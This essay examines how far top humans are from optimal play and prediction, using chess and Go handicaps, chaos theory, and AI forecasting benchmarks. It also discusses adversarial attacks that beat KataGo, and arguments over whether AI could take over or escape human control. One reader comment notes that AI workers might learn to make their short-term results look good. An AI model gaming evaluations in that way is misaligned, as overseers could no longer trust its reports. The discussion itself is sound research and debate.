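In the Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander puts chess engines' lead over top humans at 2.4 pawns, a figure he uses to estimate a ceiling for forecasting. He adds that when machines first beat the champion, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put humans back ahead. He doesn't explain where the 2.4 comes from, but the match records allow a rough check.

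Handicap matches between chess engines and grandmasters support the starting point fairly well. In March 2007, ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Rybka gave the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest a pawn and beat him 5.5–2.5, then beat Benjamin 4.5–3.5, according to ChessBase's *The Dzindzi*. *Komodo vs Humanity* notes that the Swiss grandmaster Vadim Milov could still beat Rybka 1.5–0.5 in 2008 when he had an extra pawn and the first move. By 2016, Komodo gave the grandmaster Sergey Erenburg two pawns and won 3–1, according to *Man vs Machine Historical Archive*.

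To measure larger handicaps, we need to know how many pawns each piece is worth at the start of a game. Leela Chess Zero's estimates in the Jerusalem report are about 3 for a knight, 4 for a rook and 8 for a queen, where 1 is the loss of one particular pawn. If a 2600-rated player is roughly level with Leela in slow chess when given a three-pawn handicap, the best players, rated around 2800, should need a little less. So 2.4 pawns is plausible for them when they have hours to think. It is much too low for fast games, where Caruana lost badly with three extra pawns' worth of material and Nakamura lost with four.

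These pawns don't convert into a fixed number of rating points, because a pawn is worth more to players who can use it. In Laskos' post in *Rybka odds matches and the strength of engines*, one copy of Rybka played 200 games against another that was missing a pawn and moved second. The copy with the extra pawn scored 169–31, equivalent to a lead of about 300 rating points, whereas a missing pawn would make little difference between two beginners.

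### Playing the opponent

Leela wins these games by exploiting its opponents' weaknesses, not by playing perfect chess. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains this with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses each option at random, with equal probability, can't lose in the long run, but she can't win either, even against somebody who always plays rock. To win, she has to take advantage of her opponent's habits. Similarly, a chess engine that is a knight down and assumes perfect replies will evaluate every move as losing, so it has no reason to prefer one that sets a difficult trap.

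For this reason, more computing power can make Leela worse at handicap games. Kaufman (2025) explains in the Benjamin thread that when the engine searches deeper, it rates every move as hopeless and picks the ones that would hold out longest against another engine. His team found that searching about 20,000 positions per move worked well when Leela played without a knight, but only 800 when it played without its queen. They raised the knight figure to 30,000 during the match because Benjamin, with an hour to think, could see through more traps than the imitation grandmasters they had tested against.

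A handicap result therefore reflects both how often people make mistakes and how good the machine is at provoking them. The improvement between the Navara and Liang matches probably came mostly from Leela getting better at provoking mistakes, since people did not become much worse at chess in nine months. The size of the handicap is thus a poor measure of how far Leela is from perfect play, although the human mistakes were real whether or not Leela provoked them.

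### Stones in Go

In a handicap game of Go, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. Two stones are worth about 20 of the board's 361 points. Before AlphaGo, professionals often guessed they would need three or four stones against a perfect player.

In January 2018 the Tencent program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then generally considered the best player in the world, a two-stone handicap and won. In December 2019 Lee Sedol played a three-game farewell match against the Korean program HanDol. He won the first game with a two-stone handicap, lost the second without one, and lost the third with two stones again. So by the end of the 2010s the best programs were about two stones ahead of the best professionals.

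DeepMind estimated in 2017 that a newer version of AlphaGo was three stones stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. Those three stones can't simply be added to the earlier version's lead over Lee, because the estimate came from games between the two programs, and DeepMind warned that it didn't carry over to games against people. Professionals' old guess that they were three or four stones from best play may yet turn out to be about right.

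### When extra skill is worthless

A careful ten-year-old can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and then even a superintelligence could do no better than draw against her. The shared-limit view is right about tic-tac-toe, but only because the game is so easy.

Marion Tinsley, the greatest champion of draughts (checkers), lost fewer than ten serious games between 1950 and his death in 1995. In 1994 he played the program Chinook and drew all six games before illness forced him to withdraw. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, notes that Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues later proved that draughts is a draw with perfect play, whereas chess and Go are too large to expect a complete solution soon. Tinsley apparently played so close to perfectly that a perfect opponent could have gained very little against him.

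In chess, some handicaps must also be too large for any skill to overcome. A grandmaster with a king and queen will beat a lone king, however well it is played. Alexander asked Anthropic's model Fable about this. Its answer was that no AI could win after giving up its queen at the start, and that the advantage of perfect play over grandmasters probably levels off at three to five pawns. Alexander couldn't follow the reasoning and doesn't rely much on the answer.

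The claim about the queen is already false at very fast speeds. Blass's thread includes Kaufman's tally of one-minute games that Leela played without its queen against people whose Lichess ratings for such games were above 3000. Leela won 338, drew 50 and lost 58. With ten minutes on the clock, however, Benjamin took 94% of the points from the same position, and he would presumably do better with an hour.

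Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a handicap between these extremes, in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could beat it over 30 games. Several grandmasters tried and failed before Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, won the prize. On average, people took more than 70 moves to beat Leela, and they often failed to win endings where they were still a piece ahead.

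Whether a handicap can be overcome therefore depends on how reliably the other player can turn the advantage into a win. Few people lose with an extra queen and an hour to think, but even excellent players usually lose with an extra queen if they have only a minute.

### What more computing power adds

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso studied chess, Go and three areas outside games. They found that performance improved roughly linearly as computing power grew exponentially. In chess and Go, each doubling of computing power therefore adds a roughly constant number of rating points.

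Andy Jones tested this more cleanly in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained many programs to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board, and varied the computing power used to train them. In the middle of the range, training with ten times as much computing power added about 500 Elo points, or 150 per doubling. By the Elo formula, a program trained with twice its opponent's computing power should win about 70% of games.

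Returns to computing power diminish quickly when measured by rating, since the thousandth computer adds far less to a program's rating than the second. But they increase slightly when measured by the odds of winning, because the Elo scale is logarithmic and every 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. At 500 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, the odds grow in proportion to computing power raised to the power 500 ÷ 400, or 1.25. A program with ten times its opponent's computing power is therefore an 18-to-1 favourite.

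Jones' curves flatten when the programs reach perfect play. Each extra row and column multiplied the computing power this required by about seven, which adds up to a factor of nearly 120,000 between a 3 by 3 board and a 9 by 9 board. Hex thus shows both the exponential growth that the hardness argument relies on and steady gains from extra computing power until play is perfect. The growth determines how much computing power it takes to reach perfect play, but we can infer little from it about how close humans are.

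Chess ratings also flatten because two strong engines with plenty of time usually draw. This is partly why doubling an engine's thinking time adds much less to its rating in slow games than in very fast ones. The draws could mean that the engines are nearly perfect, or that a player can make many small errors in chess without losing. Kaufman expects progress in handicap chess to continue much faster than is possible in the standard game, which suggests that the rating lists understate how much better machines can still become at beating people.

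### Teams, and people with machines

At a summit in Wuzhen in May 2017, AlphaGo won by resignation against a team of five leading Chinese professionals, even though they could discuss every move: Chen Yaoye, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue, Tang Weixing and Zhou Ruiyang. Ke Jie lost all three of his individual games against AlphaGo at the same event.

One game is a small sample, and the five players had little practice as a team. But players with the same training share many blind spots, so discussion may not add much. Larger teams have done well in chess. In 1999 Kasparov played a four-month game against more than 50,000 people online, who suggested and debated moves before voting on each one. He won only after a long struggle, and the crowd played far better than most of its members could have alone. Nobody has tested whether such a team could close a gap of several hundred rating points.

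For a while, people working with machines could play better than machines alone. In 1998 Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which both players may consult a computer, in a match against Veselin Topalov. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, so the computers seem to have evened out the difference in their play. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. They used three ordinary computers and finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Their skill was largely in knowing which program to trust in which position.

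As the engines improved, people had less to contribute. Naroditsky's *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* describes a test of whether a grandmaster's help could make up for using a weaker engine against a stronger one. "Man vs Machine Historical Archive" gives Stockfish's overall score in such computer-assisted matches as 5–1. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, nearly all games in the world championship finals now end in draws. So the period in which a good player could clearly improve on the best available engine seems to have lasted ten to twenty years.

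### Holes in superhuman play

Go programs far stronger than any professional turned out to have serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program purely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by steering them towards a rare formation of stones whose danger KataGo did not recognise until too late. The attacker was otherwise weak enough that amateurs beat it easily.

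Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned to exploit the same weakness and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without computer help during play. Other Go programs had similar blind spots. In 2024 several of the same researchers tried three fixes for KataGo, including extra training on the dangerous positions and a different kind of neural network. The fixes helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

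These failures happened because KataGo's training included too few positions of this kind, not because the positions are computationally hard. An amateur can see the danger at a glance. This supports quite a strong form of the narrow-region view. Even within one game, with instant feedback and millions of practice games, KataGo was superior only in the positions its training had prepared it for. We should probably expect more such failures in fields where practice is scarce.

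However, nobody found this weakness through ordinary play. The researchers had to train a program against a frozen copy of KataGo over a very large number of games. A grandmaster might have equally bad weaknesses, but nobody can play a million games against a fixed copy of her. Leela's handicap games are perhaps the closest thing to such an experiment, and they exposed many weaknesses in human play.

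People can exploit weaknesses in the handicap versions of Leela as well. In the replies to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), a club-level player posted three games he had drawn after starting with an extra rook. He blocked the position with a wall of pawns and then moved his king back and forth, once for more than 60 moves. He still lost 11.5–2.5 over 14 games.

### Are games a special case?

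Chess and Go have fixed rules, no hidden information and undisputed results, and they allow almost unlimited practice. One version of AlphaGo played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, while a professional who played five games a day for 50 years would play about 91,000. Some readers of Alexander's draft objected that chess is therefore close to an ideal field for AI. He replied that this makes a superhuman player easier to build, but doesn't change what chess shows about how far top humans are from the best possible play.

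He is right that unlimited practice helped the machines find better moves, but those moves had always been available. Professionals had studied Go for centuries, and many of them considered invading the corner early to be bad play until AlphaGo did it successfully. In a 2023 study of 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021, Minkyu Shin and colleagues found that the quality of professionals' decisions changed little for decades, then rose soon after superhuman programs appeared. Before 2016, an observer could easily have mistaken that long plateau for the limit of the game.

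This is direct evidence on Aaronson's question of whether evolution and culture have already found most of the good heuristics. In Go they had not, despite strong incentives and quick feedback. Most professions get slower and less reliable feedback than Go players, which suggests that their experts may be even further from the best possible performance. But Go and chess involve no chance, so a player can keep improving her results by finding better moves until she plays perfectly. Where outcomes are partly random, experts can make many mistakes and still come close to the best achievable result.

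## Prediction and long-range planning in chaotic systems

A prediction of next month's weather or a company's sales in ten years can fail because the calculation takes too long, the forecaster lacks information, or the outcome is truly random. Arguments about the limits of superhuman AI often fail to distinguish these causes, although greater intelligence helps much more with some than with others.

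The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson made the first attempt to calculate the weather from the laws of physics, which he published in 1922. Working by hand, he took about six weeks to produce a six-hour forecast. Faster machines and better methods have since removed this shortage of computation almost entirely. Intelligence can usually ease such a shortage, except where a process is computationally irreducible.

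Richardson's forecast was also badly wrong, mainly because of errors in his starting data. The meteorologist Peter Lynch later got a reasonable forecast by smoothing the same data, so a cleverer forecaster could have done better with the data Richardson had. Intelligence also helps people decide what to measure next, but it can't recover a fact that no instrument recorded and that left no trace in the rest of the data.

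Intelligence helps least with predicting truly random events. On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing determines when a particular radioactive atom will decay, so a superintelligence could only calculate the probability that it decays in the next hour, as physicists already do. Much of what people call chance is more predictable than this. In the forum discussion *You can’t predict a game of pinball*, one commenter gives the example of a fair coin, which is random to us but which a robot with a high-speed camera could predict in mid-air. The *irreducible error*, which remains for any predictor because the outcome is random or the needed information is unavailable, may therefore be smaller than the best human's error.

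### The prediction horizon

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation from the middle, typing in 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The new run matched the old one closely at first, then became completely different. A system is *chaotic* if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially while its motion stays within bounds.

Suppose a forecaster's estimate of today's temperature is wrong by a small amount δ. While the error is small, it grows at a rate proportional to its size, so after t days it is δe^(λt). The constant λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the growth rate per day. Her forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error she can tolerate. If that happens after T days, then δe^(λT) = Δ, and taking natural logarithms gives

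T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

T is the *prediction horizon*. If errors double every two days, λ is ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who starts with an error of 0.1 degrees and can tolerate 3.2 degrees can forecast ten days ahead, because the error reaches her limit after five doublings. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would add (1/0.35) × ln 1,000, or about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement would add only another 20. Greater precision therefore extends the forecast only slightly, just as greater computing power only slightly increases the size of an exponential-time problem that can be solved.

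A more intelligent forecaster can reduce δ by making better use of her measurements, and she can fix mistakes in her model that would add further errors. But greater intelligence doesn't change λ, because λ is a property of the weather.

### Why the atmosphere has a finite limit

By this formula, forecasters could predict the weather as far ahead as they liked if they measured precisely enough. Lorenz argued in 1969 that this isn't true of the real atmosphere, because errors in small patterns of air grow much faster than errors in large ones. An error in the position of a gust soon spoils the forecast for the surrounding cloud, and that error later spoils the forecast for the storm.

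Suppose errors in patterns 500 kilometres across take one day to spread to patterns 1,000 kilometres across. Under the usual theory of turbulence, each time both sizes are halved, the spread takes about 0.63 times as long. An error that begins in tiny patterns then reaches the 1,000-kilometre patterns in 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … days, which adds up to no more than about 2.7 days. Each time a forecaster halves the size of the smallest pattern she can measure, she gains less time than before, and all the halvings together gain her only a few days.

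Those figures are illustrative. Lorenz himself estimated that individual cumulus clouds are predictable for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days and the largest patterns for a few weeks. There would be no such limit if small motions contained much less energy. The idea predates his calculation. A history of climate science from the American Institute of Physics quotes a 1957 warning of an "effective time barrier" to detailed forecasts, because disturbances too small to observe can grow into large weather systems within days.

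### What AI weather models have gained

Since the 1980s, weather forecasts have improved by roughly one day per decade, so a six-day forecast is now about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years ago. AI models that learn from decades of past weather have sped up this improvement. In June 2025 Google DeepMind reported that, in its own tests on past storms, its new model predicted the paths of tropical cyclones five days ahead about as accurately as the leading conventional system did three and a half days ahead.

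The gains for everyday weather seem to be smaller. Huawei's Pangu-Weather, published in 2023, could mostly forecast 10 to 15 hours further ahead than the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with the same accuracy. The Centre began running its own AI model alongside the conventional one in February 2025, and reported that it was up to 20% better on some measures. These AI models start from essentially the same measurements as conventional models, so their gains come from using the information better.

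Better measurements could extend forecasts somewhat further. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting the starting errors tenfold would add up to five days to forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics, for a total of around two weeks. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim challenged the two-week limit. They adjusted the starting conditions of DeepMind's GraphCast model until its forecasts matched the weather that followed, and found that it then kept some skill for more than 30 days. Forecasters can't make this adjustment in advance, because it requires knowing the later weather. AI models may also be unsuited to finding the limit, since Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather does not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors.

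Weather forecasting is probably the best case for the shared-limit view outside cryptography. People with supercomputers can already forecast to within a week or so of the apparent limit of predictability, so no AI system can be very far ahead of them. An AI system does have an enormous lead over someone with only a barometer and a view of the sky.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) applies the same reasoning to pinball. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each of radius R = 2 centimetres and separated from its neighbours by L = 5 centimetres. Two possible paths for the ball start out parallel, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, the paths meet its surface at angles that differ by at least d/R. The bounce doubles this difference, so the paths are at least 2Ld/R apart by the time the ball reaches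 the next disk. Since 2L/R is 5, each bounce multiplies any error in the ball's position by at least five.

If a player knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre, the error grows to the radius of a disk in about three bounces. This takes six bounces if she knows the position to a thousandth of a millimetre, and 12 if she knows it to the width of an atom. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle stops her from going much further, because knowing the position more precisely makes the ball's speed less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces.

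The calculation is sound, and 12 bounces is about four times as many as a player with good eyesight could predict. Heninger also concludes more broadly that someone who can't predict a system can't plan a strategy that works consistently, so chaos limits skill. Most commenters on *You can’t predict a game of pinball* reject this step, and the original post contains the best evidence against it. Professional players rarely let the ball bounce among the disks. They catch it with the flippers and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. According to a tweet by Gwern quoted in the discussion, professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to continue.

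Chaos therefore limits how well anyone can predict the ball's motion in one part of the table, but it has little effect on the score. One commenter adds that a machine only has to outplay people, not overcome the physical limits on prediction, and that a player with perfect timing who never got tired would win almost every competition. Another lists ways to get a high score without playing well, such as steering the ball with a magnet or reprogramming the pinball machine.

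### Controlling what nobody can predict

People usually credit the mathematician John von Neumann with saying, "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." But Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* explains that the quotation is the physicist Freeman Dyson's description of a talk von Neumann gave in about 1950. Von Neumann had the weather in mind. If a small disturbance can grow into a storm, a small, well-chosen push should be able to prevent one.

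Control can work without long-range prediction because each correction makes the error small again. Suppose a controller measures a system's state with error δ and corrects it every τ seconds. Between corrections the error grows to δe^(λτ), where λ is the system's Lyapunov exponent. As long as the next correction can undo an error of that size, control can continue indefinitely. The controller's prediction horizon has to be longer than τ, but it can be much shorter than the task.

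When an 18-centimetre pencil stands on its point, its tilt grows roughly ninefold every quarter of a second. Even if the pencil started within an atom's width of perfect balance, it would fall over in less than three seconds, and nobody could predict which way. Hardly anyone can balance a pencil on a fingertip, because people take about 0.2 seconds to react and the tilt grows about sixfold in that time. A machine that corrects the tilt every hundredth of a second can balance the pencil easily without understanding pencils any better than people do, because the tilt grows only about 10% between corrections.

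A commenter in the pinball discussion points out that speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another. Fusion reactors called tokamaks use fast rather than sophisticated control systems to hold very hot, unstable plasma that would otherwise escape in milliseconds. An upside-down pendulum will stay upright without any measurement or prediction if its pivot vibrates fast enough.

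This kind of control has worked much less well on the weather. ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022) describes how two Japanese scientists used tiny nudges to keep a very simple model of a chaotic flow in one of its two regimes. The real atmosphere can vary in vastly more ways, and a small push usually moves it from one unpredictable motion to another.

The horizon formula also implies a limit on steering a chaotic system with small pushes. An earlier push needs less force, but whoever makes it has to predict its effect. If disturbances double every two days, acting 20 days ahead takes about a thousandth of the force needed on the day. Someone whose forecasts are good for only ten days can reduce the force by a factor of about 32 at most. A mature hurricane releases heat at many times the rate at which the world generates electricity, so a thirty-second of the force is still far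 too much to supply.

Control also fails when the results of an action come too late. A government that changes how schools teach reading may wait ten years to learn whether adults read better, and by then it can't correct the lessons those adults had. Control fails too when the first mistake is irreversible, or when an opponent is working against the corrections. Sometimes the controller can avoid these problems by acting on something else. The same commenter suggests that a government that can't steer a hurricane can stop subsidising insurance for houses on the coast, so that fewer people live in its path. That requires no forecast of any particular storm.

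### Missing data

Between 1962 and 1983, American researchers in Project Stormfury tried to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into them. Some of the hurricanes weakened, but the researchers later found that untreated hurricanes often changed in the same way. Nobody could observe what a treated hurricane would have done untreated.

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that gaps like this limit machines as much as people. They focus on identification problems, which don't shrink as the sample grows. For example, if a patient receives one drug, no one can observe what would have happened to her on another. Many people also refuse to answer surveys, and recent American election polls commonly get replies from fewer than 2% of the people they contact.

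Suppose a clinic gives 1,000 patients a new treatment and a year later can find only 600 of them, of whom 80% have recovered. The clinic knows that 480 patients recovered, but the other 400 may all have recovered or may all still be ill, so the true recovery rate is between 48% and 88%. In general, if the clinic observes a share p of its patients and a share m of those recovered, the rate lies between pm and pm + (1 − p). The width of this range is the share of patients who are missing, so it would be the same if the clinic treated a million patients and lost touch with the same proportion.

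The clinic still has to choose a treatment. Suppose the old one is known to cure 60% of patients, while the new one may cure anywhere from 48% to 88%. A doctor who wants the best worst case will choose the old treatment, since 60% is better than 48%. Another doctor may want to minimise her greatest possible regret, which is the difference between the cure rate she gets and the one she could have had. She will choose the new treatment, because she could lose at most 12 percentage points with it, compared with 28 with the old one. Both rules are reasonable, and more computing power would not show which one to use. If the old treatment cured only 40%, both doctors would choose the new one, even though its range would be just as wide.

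Dominitz and Manski explain that only a different kind of data or an added assumption can narrow the range. Researchers often assume that data are missing at random, for instance that the 400 lost patients recovered as often as similar patients who came back. Dominitz and Manski criticise this assumption as convenient but often not credible, since patients may not return because they are well or because they have died. They also report no sign so far that the dominant kind of AI system will outperform humans at such problems.

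No intelligence can narrow the range of 48% to 88% using only the clinic's data and no assumptions. But forecasters make assumptions, and some make better ones than others. When 98% of people don't reply, a poll by itself is compatible with almost any election result, yet the final polling averages in American presidential elections usually miss by only a few percentage points. A researcher could also visit a random 50 of the clinic's lost patients and learn a great deal about the other 350. It is an open question whether machines will be better than people at choosing assumptions and follow-up studies, and we can't answer it from the bounds.

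A participant in the pinball discussion makes a similar argument about AI systems that learn mainly from text. Reading everything written about whether a food causes some illness might reduce a system's uncertainty considerably, but beyond some limit it would need new measurements. This seems right, and it suggests that access to laboratories and sensors could matter as much as intelligence in many fields.

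### Long-range strategy

Two computer scientists, Barak and Edelman, make the most developed argument that chaos protects humanity's position. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, they accept that AI systems will surpass people in many technical fields, but doubt that this will extend to long-range strategy, such as running a large company for a decade.

They define a short-term goal as one whose result people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A mathematical proof therefore counts as short-term, even if it took years to find. People can't judge a long-term strategy with confidence until it has been carried out.

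Barak and Edelman argue that elaborate predictions lose their advantage over simple rules of thumb as the horizon lengthens, as happens with the weather. Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, similarly advises forecasters to ignore questions that are nearly impossible to answer. A superhuman strategist would therefore gain little from plans with many branches of moves and countermoves. Barak and Edelman also argue that an AI system trying to take control would face people who had AI engineers, programmers and advisers of their own, and that these short-term tools would cancel out most of the system's remaining advantages. They expect an AI engineer to be far more useful than an AI chief executive.

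The essay's main evidence is a Swedish study of men's scores on the army's cognitive tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 above it and members of parliament 0.7. Yet the chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. The essay argues that if raw thinking power were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

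Another argument is that long-range planning is hard to train. A system rewarded only at the end of a long task rarely gets a reward, because even a small chance of a dead end at each step adds up. A system learning to run a company also can't go back five years and try again, the way a chess program can return to an earlier position.

Readers raised several strong objections in the discussion under the essay, including one about the Swedish scores. If a chief executive also needs charm, stamina and luck, companies that select for all of these will have leaders less clever than the cleverest people available, even if cleverness helps at every level. The scores rise with company size, from 0.4 for the smallest group to 0.85 for the largest. All the scores also come from humans, so they are weak evidence about a mind well outside the human range.

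Another reader pointed out that the essay seems to imply that people are already close to the best possible performance at long-range strategy. Prediction in a chaotic system becomes useless beyond some horizon, but human strategists may not have reached it. If people can plan usefully two years ahead and the limit is five, a machine could have a large advantage in planning for the remaining three years. Professional Go had a long plateau before 2016, which turned out not to be the limit of how well the game could be played.

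A third objection was that the weather always returns to its usual range, whereas wealth and technology have grown for centuries. Somebody who wants influence in 20 years doesn't need to predict what the world will be like, because money, allies and better technology will probably be useful in any case. Barak replied that such trends are the predictable part of the future, that simple rules capture them well, and that everything else is noise. That is a reasonable answer about forecasting, but less so about competition, since two companies can follow the same simple rule, "invent better products", with very different success.

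Some readers also doubted that people would keep control of their AI tools. An executive who always follows her adviser's recommendations adds little to the decisions and slows them down. And if AI workers learn to make their short-term results look good, companies will have a reason to judge and train them on longer-term results. That would produce the long-term systems that the essay expects to be of little use. But one reader thought that people with AI advisers might win because others would find them more trustworthy than an AI system acting alone.

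Long-range planning also involves control. A good chief executive sets a direction, watches what happens and changes course, rather than working out ten years of moves in advance. Her results depend heavily on how quickly she notices problems and how well she responds, which are the kind of short-term skills at which Barak and Edelman expect machines to excel. People with the same tools could correct course as well, but they will be slower if a human has to approve every change. The delay matters a great deal in a cyberattack that is over in minutes, though little for a decision the company makes once a year.

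## Forecasting and persuasion as tests against expert humans

Testing Barak and Edelman's claim about long-range strategy would take at least a decade, but researchers can check two related predictions much sooner. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made them in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that machines far outperform people at chess, and attribute this to the slowness of human thought, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like chess. They argue that many tasks have a high irreducible error and that people are already close to it.

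Based on this idea, they predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and especially when they have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

The predictions are narrower than they first sound. An AI system that forecast better than the average voter, or even better than a lone expert, would not refute them, because the comparison baseline is a trained team with ordinary software. "Meaningfully" also has no number attached. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as limited patience or poor calibration. (A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.)

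Irreducible error also fits forecasting better than persuasion, because a persuader isn't estimating anything. The equivalent limit for persuasion would presumably be the share of people whom no argument could persuade.

### How to score a forecast

A forecaster who gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning also gives her a 30% chance of losing, so one result is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. Researchers therefore score many forecasts, often with the *Brier score*. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

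Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a government will fall by June and a 30% chance that oil will pass $100 a barrel. The government falls, but oil stays below $100. Her errors are 0.2 and 0.3, their squares are 0.04 and 0.09, and her Brier score is the average of the squares, 0.065. Lower scores are better. Answering 50% to both questions would score 0.25, and a perfect forecast would score 0.

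The Brier score also shows what irreducible error means here. Suppose that all the information anyone could obtain supports a probability p, and a forecaster says q. Her expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

If p is 70%, the first part of the expected score is 0.21, even for the best possible forecaster. For a forecaster who says 60%, the second part adds only 0.01, making the expected score 0.22. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, good human teams have already reduced the second part to almost zero.

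Nobody can observe p for a one-off event such as an election, so researchers can't measure the avoidable part directly. Scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable either. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. Researchers therefore compare people and machines on the same questions.

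### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus is a website where people publish probabilities for future events. Since 2024 it has compared a team of its Pro Forecasters, selected as an elite human benchmark, with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. A typical bot searches the news, gives what it finds to one or more language models and combines their answers. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of those questions. Metaculus chose the bots for the team by their results on the questions the Pros didn't answer, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions.

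For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus uses each team's median forecast. The bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of b ÷ h, where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. If the Pros gave that outcome 60% and the bots gave it 49%, the bots score about −20. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
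|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

For the first year, the bots showed no clear improvement against the Pros. Metaculus calculated that, if the teams had been equally good in the second quarter of 2025, the Pros would have had only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning as clearly as they did. Then the gap almost disappeared. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the latest comparison, which means that two equally good teams would differ by at least as much as these did 93.5% of the time. This doesn't establish that the teams are equal, because the range implied by the p-value, shown in the last row of the table, leaves room for a moderate lead on either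 side.

The Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions in spring 2026, but the bots' wins were often larger than the Pros' wins, so the wins on each side nearly cancelled out. A team can win most of the questions and still score worse on average. Suppose the right probability for a set of events is 90%, and one team says 90% while the other says 95%. The overconfident team will get the better score nine times in ten, but it will lose on average because its penalty the tenth time is so large.

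Few of the questions are about elections, Narayanan and Kapoor's example. Others are about how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter or whether OpenAI will file to go public by March. In spring the bots did better than the Pros on numerical questions and worse on the rest, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small. The near-tie is therefore good evidence about short-term forecasting in general but weak evidence about forecasting geopolitics.

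### Why a cup win and a team comparison can disagree

On 5 September 2026 an AI system for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth, while people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak on a ship would spread to at least five people who had not been on board. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on it.

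In the team comparison for the same season, the Pros finished very slightly ahead. This isn't a contradiction, because the cup measures something else.

The cup ranks individual entrants, while the team comparison pools ten forecasts. If ten people each miss the best available estimate by about 10 percentage points, and their errors are independent, their average will typically miss it by only about 3. A person who enters the cup alone doesn't get this benefit, but a bot often does, because many bots run several models several times and combine the answers.

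The people who enter the cup are also not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, as Hindustan Times notes. This may matter more than pooling. When Wilson ranked Pros and bots individually on the summer questions, Pros took the top four places, so the best human forecasters could apparently still beat every bot, at least on those questions. In spring, nine of the ten Pros had beaten every bot.

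Luck affects a ranking too. If four bots and one person are equally skilled and far better than everyone else, a bot will win 80% of the time. The cup also rewards whoever is closest to the right answer for longest, so it helps to check the news every day for four months, which is easier for a bot than for a person. By contrast, Metaculus scores the team comparison mainly on the forecasts standing at one moment.

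The team comparison is the better test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. But the Pro "team" is a median that Metaculus computes, and ten people who argued with one another might do better. The bot team could probably improve too. Wilson found that pooling all 274 summer bots lowered the score to −12.08, so the choice of bots matters a lot.

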